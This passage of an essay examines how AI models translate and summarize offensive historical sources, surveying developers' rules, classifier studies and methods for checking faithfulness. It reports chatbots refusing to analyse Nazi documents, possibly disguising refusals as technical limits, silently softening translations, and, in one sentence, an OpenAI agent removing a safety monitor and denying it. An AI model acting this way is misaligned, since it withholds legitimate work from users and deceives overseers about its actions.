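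TimeCapsule, like talkie, gives a lopsided picture of its period. In its training text, words like "he" outnumber words like "she" by five to one. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two humanities scholars a mix of genuine Victorian and machine-written excerpts, each scholar mistook about 40% of the genuine ones for machine output. If invented Victorian bigotry becomes common, people may find it easier to dismiss real examples as fake.

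A faithful translation or summary doesn't always have to spell out a slur in full. Most English-speaking adults know which word "the n-word" stands for, and Stojnić and Lepore point out that people use asterisks and altered spellings to make slurs less hurtful. A masked slur therefore preserves nearly all the evidence and hurts readers less, provided that they can identify the word. Someone still learning English may not be able to, and hardly anyone could identify a masked insult that fell out of use in 1880.

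Asterisks can mask a slur, but they can't soften a polemical claim, such as that the Jews are a plague, and leave it intact. Because the debate is mostly about slurs, it can make softening seem to change a text like Luther's less than it does.

### The case for softening

A full text distresses some readers more than others. For most people, Reed's speech is an unpleasant piece of history, but for a Black reader it may repeat something a stranger shouted last week. Content warnings don't seem to reduce distress, whereas a milder text removes some of what causes it. The argument for softening is strongest when readers have little choice, as in a compulsory class or on a museum wall, and much weaker when an adult has pasted in a document and asked what it says.

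Children are the clearest case. *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), the antisemitic book that Waddington asked ChatGPT about, was written for children. A class of ten-year-olds would learn more about how the Nazis taught children to hate Jews from a plain account of the book's purpose, with one short extract to discuss, than from a complete and lively translation. Leaving out most of the book isn't sanitization if the pupils learn how vicious the rest is.

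Waddington's experience also illustrates the worry that models will recirculate propaganda. In one session ChatGPT offered a link to what it described as a scholarly resource on the book. It gave no warning about the linked file, which was on the Internet Archive, and Waddington recognized it as a neo-Nazi edition only after opening it. The edition's preface honours the publisher, Julius Streicher, as a martyr.

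ChatGPT only linked to the stories, so it neither kept nor softened their language. The danger came more from the false description and the admiring preface than from the harsh wording. A milder version with the same preface might have been more dangerous, because it would have put fewer people off. A student following the link would have needed one accurate sentence about who published this edition and why.

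Waddington had the opposite problem with other Nazi documents. One chatbot would not analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed plans for war. Prosecutors used it at Nuremberg, and undergraduates have studied it for decades. Another time, a system began reading the record of Hitler's November 1939 conference with his commanders, then stopped and claimed it couldn't process the file. Waddington interprets these as refusals disguised as technical limits. If Waddington is right, the systems withheld evidence against the Nazis, while ChatGPT recommended a book from Nazi admirers. But the technical failures could have been real.

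A model probably helps propagandists most with texts that nobody has translated. *Mein Kampf* is available in many languages, so refusing to translate a page of it protects hardly anyone. An obscure antisemitic pamphlet from the 1890s may exist only in Romanian, and a model could produce a fluent English version in minutes. This is a real drawback of translating faithfully, although the same version would be useful to historians of Romanian antisemitism.

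### One speech, four readers

How much each argument matters depends on who is reading Reed's speech. A historian of the League of Nations needs to see the slur, and to know that Reed applied it to a Honduran and an Indian as well as a Liberian. If a translation has "a representative from Liberia, one from Honduras and one from India", Reed seems to be objecting to a rule that gives every country one vote, which is a respectable argument but not the one he made. The distress argument matters little for a historian who chose the topic.

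The historian may also ask whether it is fair to judge a senator of 1920 by today's standards, but that is no reason to soften the speech. Anybody who wants to excuse Reed by saying that other senators talked the same way has to compare his words with theirs, and a polite translation removes the evidence for that excuse as well as the evidence against him.

The two sides are easier to reconcile in a classroom. The teacher can say that Reed used a racist slur for all three men and then discuss why, so the pupils learn the speech's real argument without hearing the word. They would not learn that argument from the version with three representatives, even if its writer meant well.

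The hardest case is a descendant of the people described, such as the great-granddaughter of a Liberian diplomat. The speech may hurt her more than other readers, but she also has an especially good claim to know what powerful men said about her family. A model can't tell from her background which matters more to her. Kennedy, who has been called the slur, defends quoting it, but many others who have been called it never want to hear it again. A model could begin with an accurate description and offer the full text, since it is hard to see why anyone else should decide that she is better off not knowing.

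A propagandist might want either version. A white nationalist would probably like the whole speech without annotations, while someone trying to make Reed respectable would prefer the softened version, which reads like a sober defence of national independence. When the Nazi government vetted the English *Mein Kampf* in 1933, it asked for cuts. Softening is therefore not a safe default, even for a developer who cares only about preventing misuse.

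When asked to translate an offensive historical speech, a model usually can't tell a historian from a propagandist, because both make the same request. Refusing both would inconvenience the historian more, since the propagandist can find the speech elsewhere. Turning the speech into a leaflet for today's voters is different, because that would create new propaganda, which the need for a faithful translation doesn't justify.

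### Does marking a change make it honest?

Marking a change mostly answers the objection that softening deceives readers. Anyone who reads "a [slur] from Liberia" can tell that Reed used a slur. A familiar convention can also make a change clear without a note. Kennedy and Volokh found one obscene insult for women in more than 1,500 court opinions but only once in a database of 48 major American newspapers, as part of a metal band's name. Readers know that newspapers avoid such words, so dashes in a quotation mislead few of them. Volokh still objects to the practice, and moved a blog away from *The Washington Post* in 2017 largely because the paper censored vulgar words in quotations.

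But a mark may not show how harsh the original was. Stojnić and Lepore emphasize that slurs for the same group differ in severity, and that competent speakers argue about which is worse. "[Slur]" could stand for any of them. A model could write "[one of the harshest slurs of the time]", but the reader would have to trust that description, as with Cotham's brackets. Someone who copies a sentence into an essay may also remove the brackets, and the next reader won't know the wording was changed, even though the translator had marked it.

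Disclosing a change doesn't settle whether it was justified, either. If the jury in King's case had read "[offensive remark]", nobody would have lied to them, but they would have lacked the evidence they needed. An adult who asks for a full translation and gets a clearly labelled softened one has a similar complaint.

Marking does least for the people whom a source attacks. A translator who explains every choice has been loyal to the reader, but a Jewish reader may still object to a translation of Luther's tract simply because it adds another fluent copy of the abuse. No bracket or note can answer that objection, which applies even to a perfectly honest translation. The objection is a good reason not to show the abuse to people who never asked for it, but it doesn't justify giving a milder translation to those who did.

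## What do AI developers' rules say about rendering offensive sources?

Companies that build chatbots have written rules that bear on these arguments, though none seems to have written them with sixteenth-century polemic in mind. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a rule about translation (OpenAI, 2025). A major revision followed a year later. OpenAI admits in the document that its working models do not yet fully follow it, so the Spec is evidence of what the company wants rather than of what users will get.

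### Text that the user supplies

The 2025 version tells models to comply with "limited requests" to translate, paraphrase, summarize or reformat text that the user has directly provided, even if the result would normally count as restricted or sensitive content. Restricted content includes weapons instructions and private personal data, and sensitive content includes erotica and gore.

OpenAI reasons that transforming a text adds little risk when the user already has it, and that many other tools can translate it anyway. The first reason is weaker when the user can't read the original. A propagandist who has a Romanian pamphlet but can't read Romanian, for example, needs a translation to learn its arguments. The second reason still holds, because ordinary translation software would provide one.

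The exception covers only text that the user includes, so a historian would need to paste in a chapter of Luther's tract rather than just give its title or a link. It also doesn't define "limited", so while one page surely counts, all 135 pages of the tract may not.

The model also may not "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content. Editors routinely infer missing text, for example by printing a guess in square brackets where damp has destroyed half an insult in a letter. A model following the rule literally would leave a gap. Under the same rule, Hetata could not have completed the insult that El Saadawi may have left unfinished.

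The exception also requires the model to output only material drawn from the user's text, without adding new disallowed content. No translator can meet this condition literally, because every English word in a translation of Luther is new. A model that tries to meet it has a reason to choose the milder of two possible English insults, since the harsher one might count as an addition. The exception includes no warning against softening the source. Similarly, Meta's researchers measured added toxicity but not deleted toxicity.

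### Does the exception cover slurs?

OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec a rank. "Root" rules are at the top, and neither the developer of an application nor its user can override them. "Guidelines" are at the bottom, and context can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

The rule on hateful content is a root rule that bars slurs, insults and dehumanizing language aimed at protected groups, such as races and religions. A slur in a soldier's letter therefore comes under a much stronger rule than an ordinary swear word in the same letter.

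The exception for supplied text is also a root rule, but it overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content. It therefore covers a slur only if hateful content counts as "sensitive", which the Spec leaves unclear.

The order of the Spec suggests that the exception covers hateful content. The hateful-content rule comes after the heading "Sensitive content in appropriate contexts" and the rules on erotica and extremism, and the exception comes shortly afterwards. OpenAI also lists content moderation among the legitimate uses of the exception, and moderators handle a great deal of hate speech. However, the Spec's only named examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore, and neither of its two worked examples of the exception involves hate speech. In one, the model translates a question about buying cannabis into German, and in the other it extracts names and phone numbers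 from an alumni directory.

If two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction", which for a translator means refusing to translate. But there may be no conflict here, because the hateful-content rule allows a model to refer to or depict hateful content objectively in a critical, analytical or educational context, provided it doesn't endorse the content.

Both readings therefore let a model translate Luther for a historian. Under the exception, the model can provide the translation alone, while under the hateful-content rule it should add context. The first reading seems better, since an exception that excluded hate speech would be nearly useless to moderators, but a model could learn either reading from the rules' wording.

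The Spec does apply something like the use-mention distinction to commands. If a pamphlet tells its readers to burn a synagogue, the quoted command has no authority over the model. If OpenAI had added that a quoted insult is likewise not the model's own, it would have settled most of the question of how models should render offensive sources.

### A slogan from the 1930s

OpenAI gives an example of how much context it expects. A user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. In the approved answer, the model quotes an antisemitic slogan from a 1930s leaflet, labels it as propaganda reproduced for education, and explains that it dehumanizes people. In the violating answer, the model quotes the same slogan, dates it to the 1930s, and adds that it was common at the time.

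The second answer contains historical context but no criticism. It also leaves out the explanation the user asked for, which would make it a bad answer under any policy. The example would be more informative if the user had asked only for the slogan.

It also has little direct relevance to translation, because the user did not supply the slogan. A model could still learn from it to add a sentence of disapproval whenever reproducing an old text. That sentence would harm a translation only when mixed in with the author's words, as GPT-4o's objections were when Darawsheh asked it to correct Mark Twain.

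### Telling the user what is missing

In the Spec's overview, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to ChatGPT's behaviour, including those made because of local law, and especially those that could affect fundamental human rights. It encourages, but does not require, other companies that build on its models to do the same.

This promise covers policies, so keeping it would not necessarily show readers which sentences of a translation were affected. Suppose a government forbids chatbots to reproduce the slogans of a banned party. OpenAI could keep its promise by announcing the restriction on its website, but a historian translating one of the party's leaflets would still not know where slogans had been omitted. A mark in the translation, such as "[slogan omitted under local law]", would show each omission.

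The section on how models should rank competing instructions is more useful. It says that a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should be explicit about this and then follow the rest. But this directly follows a sentence about requests beyond the model's capabilities, and the same paragraph says that models should typically ignore instructions that a higher rule overrides. On a strict reading, a model must disclose that it can't decipher a word but not that it skipped a slur. OpenAI probably didn't intend this. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 change to its refusal style that should make answers "more helpful and transparent" around safety limits.

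In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include reducing their exposure to potentially harmful content. A 15-year-old studying *Der Giftpilz* might therefore get a milder translation than their teacher does. If neither knows this, they could disagree in class about what the book says.

### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The ranking of rules and the "red-line" principles, which contain the promise about local law, were fundamentally unchanged.

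The other two rules have probably survived as well, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions no change to the exception for supplied text or to the rule on hateful content, but it does mention unspecified adjustments to "some behavioral defaults." A rule's rank can also change, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root down to a level that users can override.

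OpenAI's new values are more relevant to silent softening than its old rules were. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes faithfulness to intent as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. This value could lead a model to keep every insult, as a historian who types "translate this" would want, or to remove the insults on the assumption that most people would be happier without them.

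OpenAI warns against that kind of guess in the revised Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may raise a concern, such as that the user might regret an angry email, but the user decides. If the model silently softens a source, the user can't decide, because they don't know there was a decision to make.

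OpenAI had already given a more political reason for the same restraint in March 2026. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that toned down Luther's writing to reduce antisemitism in the world would be acting on such a view.

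Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as including truthfulness about what the model does as well as what it knows. A model that knowingly softens "devilish" to "troublesome" and presents the result as a translation fails this test. An honesty rule can't correct a model that softens language out of habit, so developers would have to find the habit by testing and train it away.

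The value of care is harder to apply. It includes attention to the people affected and respect for "relevant social and professional norms", and those norms conflict here. Social norms discourage repeating a slur, while the professional norms of historians and court interpreters require accuracy.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes the revision's new guidance on memory. A model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and it must never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction. If a teacher asks in March for a mild version of a Nazi story for ten-year-olds and in May for a full translation of a speech, the March request should not affect the translation. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. OpenAI wrote this about remembered context,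 but it would be good advice for translation too.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model how to handle hard cases. A request to translate a text containing a slur would have been a good hard case.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. The January 2026 version absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but reproducing a slur is not one of them. For most requests, Claude has to weigh benefits against harms, partly by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. The people who paste in a racist pamphlet from the 1890s,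 for example, are probably mostly students, curators and genealogists.

Claude's constitution rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective framing. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so rather than present a weaker answer as its best, though it need not give its reasons. Knowingly softening a translation without saying so would break these rules. Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers, bans using Claude to incite or promote hateful behaviour. Because the ban depends on purpose, a white nationalist who submitted a page to promote hatred would break it, but a museum could submit the same page without doing so.

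Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bans hate speech but allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Developers can set Google's separate filter, for each category, to block text with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, or they can switch it off, which is now the default for newer Gemini models. The filter scores probability without taking account of the policy's exceptions, which are left for people to apply.

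Microsoft's filter blocks text rated medium or above by default, though a customer can raise the threshold to high without special approval. Constantin mentions that Microsoft published a rulebook for its own AI in September 2026, but the filter still applies to customers who run another company's model through Azure. An OpenAI model on Azure might therefore translate a page in line with the Model Spec and still have the result blocked by Microsoft's classifier.

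### One page for a museum label

Suppose a curator gives an AI a page from an 1890s German pamphlet that calls Jews vermin and uses two slurs, and types "Translate this for a museum label". The table shows what each set of rules implies for this request.

| Rules | What the curator should get | Where the rules leave doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, if the exception covers slurs | The whole page, slurs included | How harsh the English slurs may be |
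| OpenAI, 2025, if it does not | The whole page, with critical context | Whether the words "museum label" provide enough context |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Probably the same, with more attention to what the curator needs | Whether OpenAI changed the detailed rules |
| Anthropic | Probably the whole page, or an open statement of what is missing | How Claude weighs the harm |
| Google, default settings | No block from the adjustable filter on newer models | What the model itself does |
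| Microsoft, default settings | The whole page if the filter treats it as history, or a block if it reads the page literally | Which reading the filter adopts |

No row calls for a softened translation without a note, but the request is ambiguous and could lead a model to produce one. A museum label has room for perhaps a hundred words, and children will read it. The curator may want the full page to choose an extract from, or may want finished text for the wall. According to Mowshowitz, under the revised Spec, the model should cover both possibilities when a request is ambiguous, if it can. Here it can easily do so by translating the page in full, then drafting a short label under a separate heading and explaining that the label leaves out the slurs.

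A curator might not get this in practice. GPT-5 declined to repeat a text verbatim, though on one reading of OpenAI's exception it should have complied if a user had supplied the text. Google's filter blocked parts of Osman Agha's memoir, regardless of what the company's policy allowed for documentary purposes. A rule about honesty also doesn't guarantee that a model will report its actions honestly. Constantin reports that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The translation tests by Chu and colleagues used models from before the revision, so they can't show whether the new values have made any difference.

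## How can a reader get a faithful rendering and check it?

A developer's rules don't guarantee that the curator with the 1890s pamphlet will get a faithful translation, so somebody has to check it. Checking every sentence takes nearly as long as translating the pamphlet again. If a model could reliably identify the offensive passages, a person could check those first.

### Can a model tell which words were offensive?

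*LLMs as Annotators*, by Zhao, Siro and Hollink, tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B on 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941. The excerpts come from the ConConCor collection, and each has a highlighted word that might be sensitive, such as an old name for a colonized people. Experts and crowdworkers had already judged whether the word was offensive in that passage.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.58 among the experts and 0.51 among the crowdworkers. With the best instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.53 against the human annotators and Llama scored 0.50, so each did about as well as another crowdworker would. On the 1,254 excerpts where all the human annotators agreed, GPT-4o matched their labels 92% of the time and Llama 88%.

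Most of the errors were false alarms. Of every 100 excerpts, GPT-4o flagged about 30, and most people considered 11 of those harmless. It missed about 6 of the 25 that most people found offensive. Both models too often flagged old names for Indigenous peoples and words with colonial associations, even when the word did not refer to a person. They flagged *primitief* ("primitive") where it described conditions on a plantation, and *koppensneller* ("headhunter") where it named a type of knife.

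The models also flagged some words less often than people did, mainly words whose meaning has shifted. In some of these cases the models seem to have read the word better, though Zhao and colleagues see the lower rate as a weakness. *Marron* can mean a person who escaped from slavery, but in some excerpts it just means "brown", and *homo* sometimes has its older sense of "human". People flagged these inoffensive uses more often than the models did.

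The study also used *current* standards to decide whether a word is offensive. That suits a museum deciding what to put on its website, but a translator needs to know how offensive the word was in 1910. Models are worse at this because they tend to treat a word used only as an insult today as if it had always been one. *Chronoberg* (2025) describes a similar fault in hate-speech detectors, which confuse a word's modern connotations with its historical ones.

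Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, tried to avoid this assumption while looking for English words that had become insults or stopped being insults. At one stage they showed a model only the dictionary definitions, with the word hidden. Later they had two Gemini 3 models judge 522 words twice, once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one, and picked out the words whose judgments differed between the two roles.

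On average, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs of each model, kept the words that both models had found, and checked those by hand, which left 19 words, including "snowflake" and "scab". A reader who asks a chatbot only once which words in a letter have changed in force may get a very incomplete list.

All 19 words had changed from harmless to offensive. The researchers attributed this to their older texts, which were newspapers and rarely printed open abuse. The list therefore doesn't help with words like "devilish", which have become weaker.

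### Insults in Tudor English

The closest evidence for Luther's century comes from England. *The InviTE Corpus* (Spliethoff, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,975 sentences from books printed between 1485 and 1603, many of them about the Reformation. Specialists marked every sentence containing an *invective*, defined as anything that could disparage an opponent. Only 182 of the first 1,443 sentences, chosen at random, contained one, so the team added 532 more sentences by searching for words such as "papist" and "harlot".

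Two specialists read 1,675 of the sentences and disagreed about 219. They agreed on 87%, but their Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.53. A model can't be expected to match the specialists on sentences where they disagree with each other.

The team then tested several models. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses invectives or raises false alarms.

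| Model | F1 | Invectives missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERTh | 0.89 | 17.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.70 | 12.0% | 35.8% |

MacBERTh is a small model trained on historical English, which the team trained further on their own labelled sentences. The other two, Llama and Qwen, are general-purpose models that received only an instruction. A reader relying on Llama would miss two in five invectives, while one relying on Qwen would waste time on the third of harmless sentences that it wrongly flagged.

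Metaphors caused trouble. One writer in 1546 warned against taking every "rauenynge woulfe" with a crook in his hand for a shepherd. "Wolf" was a common insult for Catholics, but the sentence doesn't show that. Harsh words also aren't always insults, as when a worshipper confesses to being a "miserable and wretched" creature. Luther's "guests" would be harder still, because the word isn't even unpleasant.

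In *Prompting Across Time*, an overlapping team (Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues, 2026) compared models on Tudor invectives and modern hate speech. They found that the models did better on the Tudor texts, despite the unfamiliar English, because the specialists had drawn a clearer line between what counted and what didn't. Decision rules and examples helped the models more than definitions or historical background. But small changes to the instructions could change the results, and specially trained models did better overall.

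### Why toxicity classifiers fail on scanned books

Toxicity classifiers are even less suitable for finding the harsh passages. Developers usually train them on web text, while the digital text of most old books comes from scans that software has converted with some errors. Old printers used a long *s* that this software often reads as an *f*, so the word "sucks" in a sentence about a nursing infant can become an obscenity.

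*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) tested an existing classifier on public-domain texts, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The classifier tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters, which would include plenty of title pages and headlines. It also reacted to words like "fear" and "army". Lists of forbidden words did no better. In one set of old newspapers, for example, a word that now insults women always referred to a female dog or another animal.

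The team built a replacement by having Llama 3.1 rate two million passages in nine languages for bias and violence, then training a small classifier on the ratings. The classifier should suit old books better, but people had rated only about fifteen passages to guide the process. The team also told raters to disregard slurs so that the classifier would detect prejudice without overreacting to particular words, so a historian would need to look for slurs separately.

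The classifier is meant to prepare training data for new models. Texts with the highest scores go to a language model, which can add a content warning or rewrite them without the toxicity. When a text contained little except a hateful belief, the model sometimes rewrote it to oppose that belief. Arnett and colleagues set the threshold high to preserve the historical character of the collection. Even so, some of the rewritten texts would show Victorian bigots arguing for tolerance, and training on them would be poor preparation for translating what such people actually wrote.

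### A tool that explains words instead of replacing them

*Don't Erase, Inform!* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that leaves an offensive word in place and explains it. The tool works on catalogue descriptions, the same material that archivists revise in reparative description. Its vocabulary has 687 terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian, with notes on each term's history, why people object to it, and often what to write instead. More than 60 members of affected communities and their allies helped compile the vocabulary. Many of them preferred explanation to replacement because an explanation acknowledges past discrimination and the people who resisted it.

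The tool processes a description in several steps:

1. It splits the text into words, and splits German and Dutch compounds into their parts.
2. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that a plural matches a singular.
3. It looks for exact matches with the vocabulary.
4. It discards matches inside proper names, such as the Italian surname Sordo, which also means "deaf".
5. For about a quarter of the terms, which are offensive only in some contexts, a language model reads the surrounding text and decides. "Race", for example, may refer to a supposed human race or to a running race.

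To evaluate the tool, 145 volunteers, including cultural heritage professionals and members of affected communities, voted on more than 3,000 of its detections. The last two steps raised the share of correct flags from 70% to 87% but made the tool about nineteen times slower. The tool did worst in Dutch, partly because many of the Dutch terms are ambiguous.

Europeana, a website that brings together collections from across Europe, ran the tool on 7.9 million records. It produced more than 77,000 annotations, roughly one for every hundred records. This count doesn't show how many offensive terms the tool missed, and neither do the test texts, because the team mostly chose them by searching for words already in the vocabulary.

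The tool also has a free web version. According to tips from the DE-BIAS project, which developed the tool, the step for ambiguous terms is off by default, so a curator may want to turn it on when checking text such as a description of a horse race.

A translator could use the same format, translating Luther's old name for the Roma without softening it and adding a short note on who used the word and how Roma regard it now. But no vocabulary of offensive terms would flag Luther's "guests". Community members raised the related problem that catalogues often leave out their history altogether, and the researchers accept that a word-detection tool can't fully solve this.

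### What instructions achieve

A reader can also try to get a better rendering by putting example translations in the prompt. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*. They wanted translations of online posts that kept their harmful tone, so that moderators could recognize abuse in other languages. They chose 20 sentences in Singlish, a Singaporean mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. Half of the sentences were harmful. Annotators selected or wrote the best translation of each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and the team gave these pairs as examples to GPT-4o-mini, the same model that softened most offensive sentences when Ferrara and colleagues asked it for paraphrases.

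Annotators rated 200 of the resulting translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone, along with the 20 human-approved examples.

| Language | Model's translations | Human-approved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Chinese and Malay translations came close to the standard of the examples, but the Tamil ones did not, and annotators complained of softened insults and polite substitutes. Only two people rated the Tamil, and they may have been unusually strict, but they still rated the approved examples well above the translations' 2.49. The examples didn't stop the softening in Tamil, but we can't tell how much they helped overall because nobody rated translations made without them.

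A summary needs a different kind of instruction. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compares the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on Vlad the Impaler's 1462 night attack on the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The Romanian article emphasizes Vlad's heroism, while the Turkish one emphasizes his cruelty. The researchers extracted conflicting claims from the two articles, such as whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination, and had a model summarize them under four instructions.

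When told only to summarize the sources, the model often picked one side's version, and the summary scored 0.60 out of 1 for preserving the conflict. Telling it to preserve the disagreement and state which source made which claim raised the score to 1.00. So did asking for a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides, or for the work of a peer-reviewed historian. The exact wording may therefore matter less than giving the model some idea of what a good summary does.

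The experiment covered one event, and another instance of a language model did the scoring. Keeping two sources apart is also easier than conveying how harsh one of them is. "Luther says the Jews are harmful, while the Jews deny it" preserves the conflict but is a terrible summary of Luther's tract, because it leaves out the harshness. Creanga and colleagues warn against false balance when one account is demonstrably wrong.

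A sensible translation request would give the author and date, explain the translation's purpose, and ask for the original word in brackets after each insult. It would also ask the model to mark anything it leaves out or can't read. None of these studies tested that combination on an old polemic, and it may not always help. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave Llama detailed guidelines that included keeping profanity, it refused more often. Further training on translation can reduce refusals, but developers would have to do it.

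### Checking the result

The first check requires no knowledge of the source language. A reader can number the sentences of the source before submitting it and ask the model to keep the numbers, labeling any two sentences it combines with both, such as "14–15". The reader can then compare the two texts and count the missing numbers. This would have exposed all 174 missing sentences in Osman Agha's memoir. Having the model number its finished translation would not work, because it would number the remaining sentences consecutively and leave no gap where one was missing.

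Comparing sentence lengths might reveal a missing clause, which counting sentences won't. If the English is usually slightly longer than the German but one sentence is half as long as its original, the translation has probably left something out. Anyone can also check whether names and figures, such as Luther's "1400", appear in the translation. The checker should use the same edition as the translator, since early printings can differ.

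The checker should next compare the harshest passages with the original. A model can suggest some, preferably over several runs, but the checker should also search for every mention of the group under attack. That search would find "Jueden" in sentences with no insulting word, though it would still miss images that don't name the group, such as the wolf with the shepherd's crook. The checker then looks up the key words in a dictionary that covers the period. For Luther, the large German dictionary that the Brothers Grimm began is a good choice because its many quotations from him and others show how they used a word. Dictionaries can also leave out offensive words, as the first edition of the *Oxford English Dictionary* did with the two most notorious English obscenities.

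Finally, a specialist in the language and period compares a random sample of sentences with their translations. A random number generator should choose the sentences, since a person will tend to pick the exciting pages or the first ones. It helps if the specialist judges how harsh the original is before seeing the English, which might influence that judgement. A second specialist should read any doubtful cases, given how often the two experts on Tudor English disagreed. The checker should report milder and harsher changes separately, not as one average shift.

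Translating the result back into the original language is a risky way to check it. In the Singlish study, Ge and colleagues had models translate their output back into Singlish and measured how similar it was in meaning to the original. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.1 for Chinese, 80.1 for Malay and 80.5 for Tamil, even though Tamil had the worst human ratings. The comparison is rough because the scores and ratings come from different sets of sentences. But a sentence keeps nearly the same overall meaning when its insult becomes milder, so its similarity score can stay high. A reader who can't judge the original's tone won't notice the change in the back-translation either.

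### How many sentences should the specialist read?

Suppose a model has softened 5% of the sentences in a long book. The chance that one random sentence is unaffected is 0.95, and the chance that 60 random sentences are all unaffected is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 0.046. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one softened sentence. In general, if a share *p* of the sentences is softened and the specialist reads *n* of them,

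P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The same sample is much weaker when softening is rarer.

| Share of sentences softened | Chance that 60 include at least one | Sentences needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The specialist may also miss a softened sentence that is in the sample. If they recognize four out of five, the 5% rate is effectively 4%, and the chance of finding at least one in 60 sentences falls to about 91%.

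A specialist who checks 60 sentences and finds none softened can reasonably conclude that fewer than about 5% of the book's sentences are. (Dividing 3 by the number of sentences read gives this approximate limit.) The German version of Osman's memoir has 1,699 sentences, so about 80 could still be softened. If only nine were, a specialist reading 60 would miss all of them about 72% of the time.

Reading more sentences helps the specialist find softened ones, but focusing on the sentences most likely to be softened helps more. Suppose a polemic has 1,700 sentences, 100 of which attack a group, and the model has softened only 20 of those attacks. A random sample of 60 sentences from the whole book has about a 50% chance of including at least one softened sentence, while a random sample of 15 from the attacks has about a 97% chance. The specialist could read 30 sentences from the attacks and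 30 from the rest of the book, in case whoever listed the attacks missed some. The two results need separate percentages, because the rate of softening among the attacks is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole book.

This arithmetic doesn't work for a summary, which has no matching sentences to sample. The checker can instead list the source's main proposals before reading the summary, then count how many it includes. Luther's programme has seven points. A reader who had listed them would notice at once that a summary mentioning only his money for converts includes none of them.
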